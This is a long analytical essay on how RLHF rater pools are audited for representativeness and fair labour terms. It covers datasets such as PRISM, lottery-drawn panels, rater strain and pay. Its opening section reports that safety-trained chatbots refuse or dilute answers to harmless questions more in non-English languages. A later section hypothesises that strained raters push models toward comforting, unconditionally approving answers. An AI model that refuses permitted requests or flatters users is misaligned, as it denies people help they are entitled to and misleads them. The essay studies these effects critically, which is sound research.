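A model can also treat groups unequally by being less useful to some of them. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how much helpfulness people lose when a developer trains a chatbot to avoid harm. They compared four models with versions of the same models whose safety training they had largely disabled. They asked both versions harmless questions that sounded risky, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and had another language model judge which answer was more helpful.

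They define the safety cost in a language as the share of comparisons that the version without safety training wins. If that version won 60% of the time in Korean and 50% in English, the safety cost would be 10 percentage points higher for Korean speakers. Because both versions start from the same model, this method largely separates the effect of safety training from the model's weaker general ability in some languages.

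Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more for people writing in other languages than for people writing in English. It also did less to stop harmful answers in many of those languages. In Chinese, it stopped harmful answers about as well as in English, but usually still reduced helpfulness more. One model, Qwen3, lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety training barely worked in them.

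Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the safety-trained models mostly answered, but with less practical detail and narrower coverage, which a company would miss if it counted only refusals.

The method also has weaknesses. The researchers translated the questions with GPT-4o, and a language model may judge answers less reliably in Thai than in English.

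This gap is better evidence of unequal service than the exchange rates are, because it concerns the answers people receive. But it does not follow racial lines closely, since it favours a Black American writing in mainstream English over a wealthy person writing in Korean. The simplest explanation is that developers have collected more safety data in English. Profit may be one reason, since companies gain more from languages with many paying customers, but that would not make the inequality racial.

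### An experiment to trace values to raters

None of the studies described so far shows that unequal scores came from who supplied the feedback. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) comes closest. It trained models separately on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black people. Across seven kinds of model, those trained on women's feedback produced slightly less toxic text than those trained on men's. But changing who rated toxicity did not noticeably change the models' emotional awareness.

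Who gives the feedback can therefore change how a model behaves. The study does not show whether it changes how a model scores a group's name or dialect, and we can't assume that it does, because the effects did not spread from one trait to another.

A fuller experiment would recruit three groups of raters (white Americans, Black Americans and Kenyans) and give them all the same instructions, pay, prompts and pairs of answers. Some of the prompts and answers would mention racial groups in ordinary sentences, and some of the answers would be in African American English, written by its speakers. Comparing the two American groups of raters would show the effect of race within one country, while comparing Black Americans with Kenyans would show more about nationality.

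The researcher would then train a separate reward model on each pool's comparisons, for each of at least two base models. The researcher should also train reward models on random mixtures of all the raters. Models trained on different random mixtures will differ a little by chance, and those trained on different racial or national pools would have to differ by more than that to show an effect. If switching from Llama to Gemma changed the reward models more than changing the raters did, the base model would be the more important cause.

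Each pool might need about 100,000 comparisons, given how slowly comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. At 20 comparisons an hour and a wage of $16 an hour, that would cost $80,000 per pool, or $240,000 for all three. The random mixtures would add no wage costs because they reuse the same comparisons. A large developer could easily afford this, though a university might struggle to.

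The same data could test the harmlessness explanation. The researcher would remove the comparisons in which abusive text names a group, then retrain with the same raters. If "Black people" then scored higher, the cause would be the text the developer chose to show raters. If the score stayed low with every rater pool but changed with the base model, pretraining would be the more likely cause. If it stayed low only with some pools, the cause would be the raters' own judgements.

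Even a clear difference between pools would not prove that low pay contributed to it. The researcher could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of each pool higher pay and more time for the same comparisons. If both halves produced reward models with the same values, higher pay and more time would not be enough to change how the model scores other people.

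## What audits of rater pools measure

A representativeness audit can examine the raters or the finished model. A *demographic audit* compares the make-up of a feedback pool with that of a target population. If 12% of a country's adults are Black but 4% of the raters are, the pool has a third of the Black raters it would need to match the country. An *opinion audit* compares a model's answers to survey questions with the public's answers, as Elle did with seven reward models and American opinion surveys.

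A developer can pass an audit of whether its raters resemble the public and fail one of whether its model agrees with the public, or the reverse. Raters who resemble the public may be following a rulebook that most of the public would reject, or may supply too few comparisons to change values that came from the base model. Conversely, 40 raters from one city could learn to predict what the public thinks and produce a model that agrees with the public.

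Outsiders can run an opinion audit on any chatbot they can use, because the survey data are public. Anthropic's GlobalOpinionQA, for example, records how people in different countries answered questions about world issues. A demographic audit needs facts about individual raters, which developers seldom release. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), GlobalOpinionQA mainly offers national totals, while the PRISM dataset covers a wide range of countries and includes details about each participant.

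### The PRISM dataset

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific and paid them all £9 an hour. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then talked to 21 language models about topics they chose. They scored up to four answers to each opening message on a slider, with no guidelines on what made an answer good.

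Each score in PRISM links to a rater's profile, so researchers can check who is missing and retrain a model on any group of raters they choose. The British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly match census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific offered this matching only for those two countries. White, Western and educated people are overrepresented in the dataset as a whole, and *PLURAL* (2026), a newer global dataset, criticises PRISM for its Western slant and lack of diversity in values.

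One of Kirk and colleagues' experiments shows why the make-up of a pool matters. They let many different groups of people each choose one of the 21 models for everybody, then measured how much the American sample liked each choice. When 100 white people chose, the sample as a whole tended to be slightly happier than when 100 people from the representative sample chose, but non-white people were worse off. White people are the majority, so their favourites do well on average. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore miss the problem with an all-white pool, which a demographic audit would reveal immediately.

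### A missing answer

Meta has since released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. For each country, it includes a subset of raters balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, against 1% in PRISM.

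Before collecting the data, the researchers found a problem that no demographic audit would detect. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers on offer are secular, religious raters can't express their preference, however many of them are in the pool.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries, using model-generated answers they had selected to express different values, and found wide disagreement within every country. The 21 language models they tested nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression when they answered in English. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model contained at least one that leaned towards traditional values.

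They then replaced PRISM's raters with a language model that always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition, in effect creating a feedback pool in complete agreement. Models trained on its choices among PRISM's original answers barely moved towards the value. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the trained models beat the original model in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. The same language model chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so human judges might produce different percentages. But the experiment shows that a developer can recruit a perfectly representative pool and still give its raters little to choose between.

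### A panel drawn by lottery

Sana and colleagues used PRISM to test whether more representative raters produce a model that better fits the American public's values. They borrowed their method from citizens' assemblies, which select ordinary people by lottery but make sure the group resembles the population.

Each panel had quotas to match US adults on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The number of members in each category could be up to 10% above or below its target. If a group was 20% of the population, a panel of 145 needed between 27 and 31 members from it. Many different panels could meet the quotas, so a computer assigned each one a probability of being chosen. It made the chance of selection as high as possible for the rater least likely to be picked, then for the next least likely, and so on.

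Although 1,394 raters had supplied usable comparisons, no panel larger than 145 could meet the quotas, because some groups had too few raters. For example, if a quota required at least 18% of the panel to come from a group with only 26 raters in the pool, the panel could have at most 144 members. A developer can therefore learn which people to recruit next by trying to fill quotas.

Sana and colleagues drew one panel and used DPO to train a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on the panel's comparisons, giving every member equal influence. For comparison, they trained other copies on all the raters and on 230 raters from PRISM's American sample. They trained another on all the raters, weighting each by their chance of being drawn for the panel.

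The standard for judging these models came from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 US adults proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them, which led to a constitution of 75 clauses. The researchers recruited a group meant to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Race is not on that list, so the standard may under-represent some racial groups.

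OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each clause, 3,000 in all. The models answered them, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers to each question five times by how well they fitted the clause. The panel-trained model beat the model trained on the full pool 61.8% of the time. In the table, a model gets four points for coming first out of five and none for coming last.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Times training used each comparison | Average points |
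|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Full pool, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

Sana and colleagues repeated the experiment with two smaller versions of Llama, and the models ranked in the same order. Changing which comparisons a model learns from clearly changed its behaviour, but it is much less clear that the panel did best because it was representative.

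### Why the panel may have won

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. Another 27 were in Britain, and most of the rest were in other countries. The lottery matched American proportions without requiring anyone to be American, so a Black South African could fill a place meant for a Black American. Sana and colleagues did this to get enough raters to fill the quotas, and list it as a limitation. But the panel-trained model also beat the one trained on PRISM's American sample 57.6% of the time. If closeness to American values explained the panel's success, we might expect the model trained on Americans to have done better. The panel matched the US population on more attributes, though, and perhaps religion or education matters more than country here.

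The weighted version of the full pool raises a more serious doubt about whether demographic mix was the main cause of the panel's success. Sana and colleagues prove that its training loss equals the panel's loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so it has the same target demographic mix but uses everyone's comparisons. If the mix were the main cause, weighting should have helped almost as much, but the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. Even that small gain may not come from demographics, because weighting also removed the extra influence of raters who had supplied more comparisons.

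One alternative explanation is repetition. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so training used each comparison in the panel's small set about 20 times and each of the full pool's only twice. As a result, the panel-trained model moved further from its starting point. When Sana and colleagues shortened training on the two smaller groups' comparisons so that all the models moved equally far, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. Even then, training used each of the panel's comparisons about 12 times.

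The panel may also have been favourable by chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from PRISM, the groups differed considerably in which models they preferred. The 95% confidence interval around the 61.8% figure, from 60.2% to 63.4%, reflects how much GPT-5.2's rankings varied, but not how much the result might change with another panel, because Sana and colleagues trained on only one. PRISM's raters also chose their own topics, so a different panel would have supplied different conversations as well as different preferences.

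None of the five conditions included a random panel of the same size, which would have helped to separate these explanations. A better experiment would draw 40 panels of 145 people, 20 by the quota lottery and 20 at random, and train a model on each panel. If the quota panels' models usually did better, representativeness would be the likely reason. If both sets did equally well, repetition or the small number of raters would be a more likely explanation. Many laboratories could afford this experiment, since Sana and colleagues ran all of theirs on a single graphics processor.

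GPT-5.2 ranked the answers and no American read them, which adds another uncertainty. Its repeated rankings mostly agreed with one another, but that doesn't show that the public would agree with them. The Llama models also started as base models, which are poor at conversation, so some of the panel-trained model's wins could come from learning to chat better. The researchers could check this by comparing the models on questions unrelated to values, such as how to remove a stain. If the panel-trained model also won about 62% of the time on those, its success on the constitution would be weak evidence about American values.

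### Matching one attribute at a time

Sana and colleagues' quotas set a total for each attribute separately, but not for combinations of attributes. Suppose a panel of 100 needs 50 women and 12 Black people. It could meet both quotas exactly with 12 Black men, 38 other men and 50 women who are not Black, and so include no Black women.

A developer could add a quota for Black women, but the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Seven attributes with only three categories each have 2,187 combinations, so a panel of 145 would leave most of them empty. The lottery gives people with rare combinations a better chance of selection, but only if they are already in the pool.

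Small groups also give imprecise results. If half of a population prefers an answer, a random sample of 145 people will usually put the figure within about 8 percentage points of the truth. A group that makes up 6% of the population would have about nine people on the panel, and the margin of error for that group would be about 33 points. A developer can therefore learn little about what a small group thinks, even from a panel that includes the right number of its members. In PRISM, each prompt also had only one rater, so nobody can see how a group divided over the same pair of answers. Meta's dataset is better for this purpose, because at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts.

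### Matching one survey question at a time

Researchers who audit a model's opinions usually compare it with the public on each question separately, so they can miss differences in which views people hold together. Suppose half of a country supports a higher minimum wage, half supports the death penalty, and nobody supports both. A model that chooses at random whether to support each policy, with equal odds, will match both survey figures. But about a quarter of the people it simulates will support both policies, while nobody in the country does.

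Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for this problem with 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They tried to make a small language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, answer like ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives. They tried this in two ways, by telling the model which group to imitate and by using versions of it that earlier researchers had trained on Reddit posts by members of each group.

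The Reddit-trained versions came closer than the instructed model to the real answers on individual questions, but they were slightly worse at reproducing the connections between answers. The researchers measured which answers tended to go together among real people and among simulated ones, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The Reddit-trained versions scored 0.09 and the instructed model scored 0.16, both poor results compared with the 0.999 between two random halves of the real survey.

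The researchers generated each answer separately, so they could not follow a simulated individual from one question to the next and had to use the average answers of the ten groups. The experiment therefore shows whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, not how one person's beliefs fit together. Ten averages are also a small sample for estimating a correlation. Still, as the example of the two policies shows, a model could pass an opinion audit by combining views that few real people hold together.

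Some researchers instead compare models directly with raters' judgements. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examines how four small Llama and Qwen models judged abusive posts, focusing on cases where a model gave a label that no human rater had chosen. It compares each model's pattern of uncertainty in these cases with that of individual raters in an international dataset on offensive language. Of the ten groups of raters, young men from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest, but in most of the tests they were the least similar to the models.

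Lai and colleagues measured how far existing models were from a group's views, which is useful for deciding whom to recruit. They never trained the models on these raters' labels, so their evidence doesn't support their conclusion that recruiting more raters from a group isn't enough to bring a model closer to that group's views. An experiment like Sana and colleagues' could test whether those recruits would change the model.

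### The same rater on a bad day

Demographic audits don't account for how a rater changes during a shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose auditing what they call a rater's state, meaning their current mood, attention and ability to regulate their emotions. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval, particularly when a user is in distress.

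A small shift in raters' choices could have a large effect on the model. Suppose strain affects 20% of comparisons and, in those, makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If raters would otherwise divide evenly, the comforting answer's share rises from 50% to 53%, a Bradley–Terry lead of 0.12. Training that magnifies leads tenfold, as in the earlier worked example, would raise the comforting answer's share of the model's answers to 77%.

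Recruiting more raters would not remove this shift if they worked under the same conditions. Shared conditions can also make a pool less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 and make one comparison each, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements in the same group. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. An audit that reported 1,000 raters in the right demographic proportions would greatly overstate how precisely the developer had measured their preferences.

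These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the effect among raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, whose work is different. The proposed pilot study can't fill this gap, because it would only test whether the researchers can reliably measure comforting language in chatbots' answers. It would use three versions of a model whose preference training relied partly on ratings by GPT-4o, a language model that doesn't get tired.

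A developer could learn more from its own records if they showed which rater made each comparison and when, how long the rater had been working, and how many distressing conversations they had recently read. If the same raters' preferences changed during a shift, even on similar prompts, their working conditions would be a plausible cause. A list of raters by race, age and gender can't show such a change, or whether the developer treats its raters unequally.

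### What OpenAI did with the public's views

An audit can also examine the written rules that a model follows. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI then had GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

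People agreed with GPT-5's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 had already been trained on human preferences, which may have affected how it applied the rules. The 80% agreement could therefore partly reflect that training, and not only how well the written rules match people's preferences.

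The participants also rated possible criteria for a good answer and wrote their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria and a shorter version that keeps up to four popular and compatible ones for each prompt. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the participants' dominant views. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a request to explain the Islamic context. The shorter version omits this request and includes criteria for a neutral tone, evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

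When Hitzig and colleagues tested the short and full lists of criteria on new answers, each list correctly predicted a participant's preferred answer a little over 60% of the time. The short list was almost as accurate on average, so a developer who saw only that figure would have no reason to look for the criteria it left out. Anyone who has the full list can find those criteria there.

OpenAI changed some parts of its Model Spec in response to the study, postponed other changes and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. The public's views had some effect on the rules, but the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to make. It gave some reasonable grounds for caution, such as that a participant judging a single political message may not consider what would happen if someone sent millions of them. But OpenAI did not go back to the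 participants to check that its final proposals matched what they had meant.

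## Can a representative pool still treat raters unequally?

Two hypothetical feedback pools each have 600 Americans and 400 Kenyans, the mix the developer wanted, and match exactly on age, sex and race. In the first pool, everyone earns $16 an hour. Raters can explain in writing why they disagree with the instructions, and the developer cannot drop them for it. In the second pool, Americans earn $16 an hour and Kenyans earn $3. If a rater disagrees too often with the developer's staff, the developer replaces them with someone of the same country, age, sex and race. A demographic audit gives both pools the same score.

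The comparisons they produce will differ, though. Suppose raters choose between an answer with a joke and one without it. The developer's staff think the joke is harmless, but 40% of Kenyans and 10% of Americans would pick the answer without it. In the first pool, 220 raters, or 22%, would pick that answer. In the second, the developer keeps replacing raters who object to the joke until none remain.

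A reward model trained on the first pool would put the joke ahead by about 1.3 points, the natural logarithm of 78/22. In the second pool everyone picks the joke, so a bigger lead always fits the choices better and training keeps pushing the scores apart. An opinion audit might detect that the finished model no longer matches what Kenyans think, but it would not detect the pay gap.

A developer can also treat its raters equally when the pool is unrepresentative. For example, it could hire 30 nurses from one hospital in Oslo, pay them all the same, and let them rewrite the instructions. A demographic audit would rightly find that the pool resembles hardly any population of users, and people in Lagos might get worse answers because of that mismatch.

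### Inclusion on worse terms

Melamed gives a reason to expect pools like the second one, arguing that racial capitalism now uses "liberal and multicultural terms of inclusion" to rank people. An institution can let in members of every group and still value them unequally, according to how well they suit its needs. The developer of the second pool wants Kenyans in it, but keeps only those who agree with its staff and pays them less than a fifth of what it pays Americans.

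Melamed also argues that recognising people by one group identity at a time can hide power. Power is a relationship between people, so adding quotas for combinations such as Black women would not meet this objection. A list of each rater's race, age and gender does not show who writes the instructions or who may lose an income for questioning them.

The sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom, in *Where Platform Capitalism and Racial Capitalism Meet*, calls a similar pattern "exclusion by inclusion". One form is predatory inclusion, which brings marginalised people "into ostensibly democratizing mobility schemes on extractive terms", according to a definition that Kozlowska (2021) quotes in *The Sociology of Race and Digital Society*. Online degrees are the standard example. They open higher education to more people, but many lower-income African American women take out predatory loans to pay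 for them, and the colleges and lenders profit even if the student later defaults. The sociologists Louise Seamster and Raphaël Charron-Chénier used "predatory inclusion" in 2017 to describe lenders who offered Black households services they needed on exploitative terms.

Some data work fits this definition well. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, describes people who work for a full month without getting paid and "do not have anybody to report that to". They have given up their time and may have paid for their own internet access, so they can end up worse off than if they had never taken the job, like the student who defaults. But most raters are paid, and some earn more than before. Their pay may still be unfair, but "predatory" describes withheld wages and long unpaid training better than it describes the whole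 industry.

McMillan Cottom's other theme is secrecy. Digital platforms keep their data private, often citing trade secrets or security, and this hides the relationship between the people who produce something and the people who use it. Secrecy would also prevent an outsider from telling the two imagined pools apart, since the wages and removals appear only in the developer's own records. Kozlowska, a sociologist who was working on AI ethics at Microsoft, draws two requirements from McMillan Cottom's work. The first, which is the only one a demographic audit covers, is that training data should be racially representative. The second is that developers should collect the data with consent and for pay appropriate to the local economy.

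### The market for diverse raters

Several companies advertise the diversity of their workers. isahit, which supplies raters for RLHF, has 1,500 women from more than 20 countries and tells customers that this diversity "ensures that we reflect the real world". In *A workforce dedicated to AI development*, Defined.ai promises a "diverse, on-demand workforce" selected to meet each customer's demographic needs.

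Prolific, the platform that supplied the raters for PRISM, sells samples that match the British or American population. Its standard version combines five age groups, two sexes and five ethnic groups into 50 subgroups, so a sample can't leave out Black women altogether. But the smallest sample has only 300 people, so one person may represent a whole subgroup. The ethnic groups (White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other) follow the recommendations of Britain's statistics office, so Hispanic people, who make up about a fifth of the American population, have no category. Prolific doesn't yet match samples on education or socio-economic status.

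Leong's account of racial capitalism, in which institutions derive value from other people's racial identity, fits part of this market. When Prolific launched these samples, it charged extra to cover recruiting "niche participant demographics" (Cho, 2019, *Representative Samples Tool is Officially Live!*), so customers were paying partly for the raters' ethnicity. Prolific has since dropped the charge (Denison, 2024), though the samples may still attract customers.

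Leong's argument also fits rater pools imperfectly because it mainly concerns institutions that treat being non-white as "a bare marker of difference". One university, for example, digitally added a Black student, Diallo Shabazz, to a picture in its admissions brochure because it wanted his appearance, not his opinions. A company that buys a representative sample usually wants people's opinions, which may differ between Black and white raters. The brochure is most comparable to cases where a developer publicises the make-up of its pool and then overrules the people in it.

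Leong calls numerical diversity a prerequisite for equality, but objects when an institution asks "how many of them can we count?" without going on to include them. Broad categories also hide differences within groups. In a survey by a Black student organisation at Harvard, only about a third of Black undergraduates had four grandparents born in the United States. The places for Black Americans in a rater pool could similarly go mostly to recent immigrants and their children, leaving few for descendants of people enslaved in the United States.

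Leong proposes that institutions compensate people whose racial identity they profit from. This would be awkward for raters. If a vendor charged $2 more for each Black rater and passed the money on, Black and white raters would earn different amounts for the same task, and some people would have a reason to lie about their race. Shabazz's own response suggests a better approach. He sued the university and asked for a "budgetary apology", meaning money for measures against racial inequality rather than for himself. A vendor could likewise spend the surcharge on something all its raters can use, such as an independent service for settling pay disputes.

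### What defenders of audits can reply

Demographic audits are not meant to measure labour justice, and Prolific lists the limits of its samples on the page that describes them. A nutrition label can likewise be accurate without covering farm workers' wages. This is a good defence for leaving out pay but a weaker one for leaving out removals, because removing people for their opinions makes the pool a worse sample of opinion. The second imagined pool has the right number of Kenyans but none of the 40% who would have rejected the joke. Even an auditor who cares only about what Kenyans think needs to know who was removed and why.

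Defenders can also point out that missing views harm users no matter how much raters earn. Higher pay for the all-white groups in Kirk and colleagues' experiment would not have made their choices any better for non-white people. This is a strong reason to keep demographic audits, though other measures can be added to them.

The most serious reply is that critics object both when a developer leaves Kenyans out and when it hires them. If every possible pool confirms the theory, no pool is evidence for it, so critics have to say which terms of inclusion would satisfy them. Melamed argues that racism separates people from one another, which suggests that raters should be able to find out whom they work for, talk to one another and change the terms of their work, though an auditor would need more exact criteria.

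### What a fuller audit would record

Audits of working conditions already exist. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates companies against minimum labour standards, has published a follow-up assessment of Sama, which had invited it in 2023. An auditor could tell the imagined pools apart by linking such records to each rater's country and, if the rater agrees, race.

*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) has the closest published list of what to disclose. It recommends that platforms explain how they allocate tasks to particular workers or groups, limit clients' power to reject work, count working time fairly and provide mediation when workers and clients disagree. These proposals cover workers' conditions, and the table adds measures of what happens to raters' judgements.

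| What to record | What to compare | What would count as equal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay for the same task, counting unpaid time | Countries, and racial groups within each country | The same rate, or differences that follow a published cost-of-living rule |
| Access to better-paid tasks | Groups with the same tested skills | Similar shares of these tasks |
| Removals, with reasons | Groups equally accurate on questions with known answers | Similar rates, and no removals for disagreeing on matters of opinion |
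| Overrides, where the final label differs from the rater's choice | Groups judging the same pairs | No larger gap than the stated voting rule would produce |
| Surviving disagreement | How opinion divides before and after filtering | Little change within any group |
| Say over instructions | Changes that each group proposes, and the developer's response | Every group can propose changes and gets reasons, and the developer adopts some |

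In the joke example, disagreement is 22% in both pools before filtering. After filtering, it is still 22% in the first pool but zero in the second. Comparing disagreement before and after filtering requires no information about raters' race, so a developer could publish this measure even if its raters preferred not to answer demographic questions.

Overrides are harder to interpret. Suppose a group makes up 12% of a large pool and always prefers answer Y, while everyone else prefers X. The developer picks five raters at random for each pair and uses the majority's choice. A rater from the small group will be on the losing side about 93% of the time, and any other rater less than 1% of the time. This can happen even if nobody thinks less of the group. The auditor should therefore work out what gap in override rates the voting rule would produce by itself, and look for overrides beyond it.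 A developer that doesn't like the gap can change the rule, for example by training on the percentage of raters who chose each answer.

Equal pay also needs a definition. A flat dollar rate ignores differences in living costs. If pay is adjusted for those costs, raters in Kenya could earn less than others and still have a similar standard of living. Either rule may be defensible, but a developer that chooses between them after seeing its wage bill could justify almost any pay gap.

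The developer's records would not be enough, because they might omit unpaid work and objections that raters kept to themselves. Raters may not speak freely to an auditor either. In WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, one of the Kenyan association's founders says that most members keep their membership secret because they fear how platforms would react. An auditor who reached raters only through their employer would probably hear too few complaints. Pulitzer Center's *From Invisible Labor to Worker-Led AI Accountability in Kenya* (2026) describes a project, Fair Work for AI Kenya, that instead begins with data workers' own experiences.

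If a pool did well on all six measures, Melamed's claim that inclusion ranks people would be false for that pool, even if it were true of the surrounding economy. Nobody outside the companies can know how many real pools resemble the second one until developers publish removal and override rates by group.

### Data work on other terms

Some projects have tried to give the people who produce AI data more money and more say. One of the best documented is Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that builds datasets for combating online abuse. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) followed it for eight months in 2024 for *Can Data Work be Reparative?* They call data work "reparative" when it gives people harmed by a technology the standing to hold its makers to account.

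Tattle recruited 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, to write Hindi prompts that test whether chatbots respond safely to hate and sexual violence. It deliberately chose people with experience of these harms rather than a representative sample, so the group would fail a demographic audit. Tattle paid everyone 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the industry rate in India. The group met online for six 90-minute sessions, with counselling available, and produced 2,000 prompts. Tattle shared out the money left over at the end, about $10.50 per person for each session.

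Contributors also changed the categories they worked with. For this project, they pushed to replace "sex-related crimes" with a focus on sexual violence. Contributors to a separate list of more than 650 slurs noticed that some demean sex work as an occupation, and suggested "profession" as a new label. Raters who make preference comparisons could question a developer's definition of harm in the same way, although neither project involved such comparisons.

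Tattle had more trouble sharing control over what happened to the data afterwards. It asked, for instance, whether social media companies should pay for the slur list and whether contributors should receive royalties. Most contributors thought Tattle should make such decisions. Several had more urgent concerns, and one journalist asked why online abuse was a problem worth solving. Most leaned towards letting the companies have the data if it might protect people, though one wanted much tighter control. An audit should therefore record whether raters had a real chance to influence decisions, since some will reasonably decline it.

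Chandhiramowuli and colleagues think Tattle's funders would consider the method too expensive for larger datasets. Even if all 23 people had attended every session, their pay would have been only about $4,200, or $2.10 a prompt. At Tattle's pay rate, 100,000 preference comparisons would cost $67,500 if raters completed 20 an hour, against about $6,750 at a tenth of that pay. If discussion slowed raters to five comparisons an hour, the cost at Tattle's rate would rise to $270,000. A large developer could afford either amount, but a small supplier bidding against cheaper rivals could not. An experienced Indian data worker told the researchers that new companies win contracts by quoting very low prices.

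The study is limited evidence that the method works, because its lead author helped Tattle design its approach to pay and the researchers did not compare the prompts with ones from ordinary crowdworkers.

A larger project brought together 79 people from 35 countries to label news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên et al., 2026) describes how activists, journalists and researchers revised the labels as they worked. They added a label for passive phrasing that excuses the killer, for example, and persuaded the organisers to include photographs as well as text.

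The organisers aimed for what they call "tactical consensus", a working agreement that participants negotiate for one setting, rather than settling disagreements by majority vote. This went fairly well among Spanish speakers, most of whom were from Latin America. English speakers, who came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found it much harder to agree on a shared set of labels, even though a demographic audit might well prefer their more varied group. A developer could respond by keeping a separate standard for each region.

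Gao and colleagues paid the same rates in every country. The first workshop was unpaid, and later ones paid $60, or $100 for people who led discussions. Afterwards, 28 participants kept labelling articles at home for $40 to $190, depending on how many they did. Although the organisers were trying to share power, they set these amounts themselves and did not announce the rates for home labelling in advance. They considered asking participants but decided this would burden them with a question they could do little to influence. Some payments arrived late because the universities had no good system for paying people abroad. Feedback was mostly positive, though the researchers accept that unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

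Karya, a nonprofit in India, works on a far larger scale. TIME reported in 2023 that Karya paid at least $5 an hour and passed on the proceeds to workers whenever it resold their data. By July 2026, it had signed up more than 200,000 people and paid them $4.42 million in wages. That averages about $22 each, or less than four and a half hours' work at $5 an hour. Some of the 200,000 may never have done a task, in which case active workers earned more on average, and Karya describes the income as supplementary. Its founders wanted to reach 100 million Indians by 2030, according to Marketplace's *How one company hopes to alleviate poverty in India with ethical data*, and have so far reached about 0.2% of that number. Resale payments give workers a stake in the data but no say over how a developer uses it.

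Raters could also own the business that sells their judgements. *Cooperative AI?* attributes the near absence of cooperatives from AI to the enormous resources the industry requires. That convincingly explains why cooperatives don't build large models, but supplying preference comparisons takes far less money. Raters need little more than computers, an internet connection and someone to manage the work. A raters' cooperative could set its own pay and refuse to remove members for dissent, but it would still need a developer willing to pay more than the lowest bidder charges.
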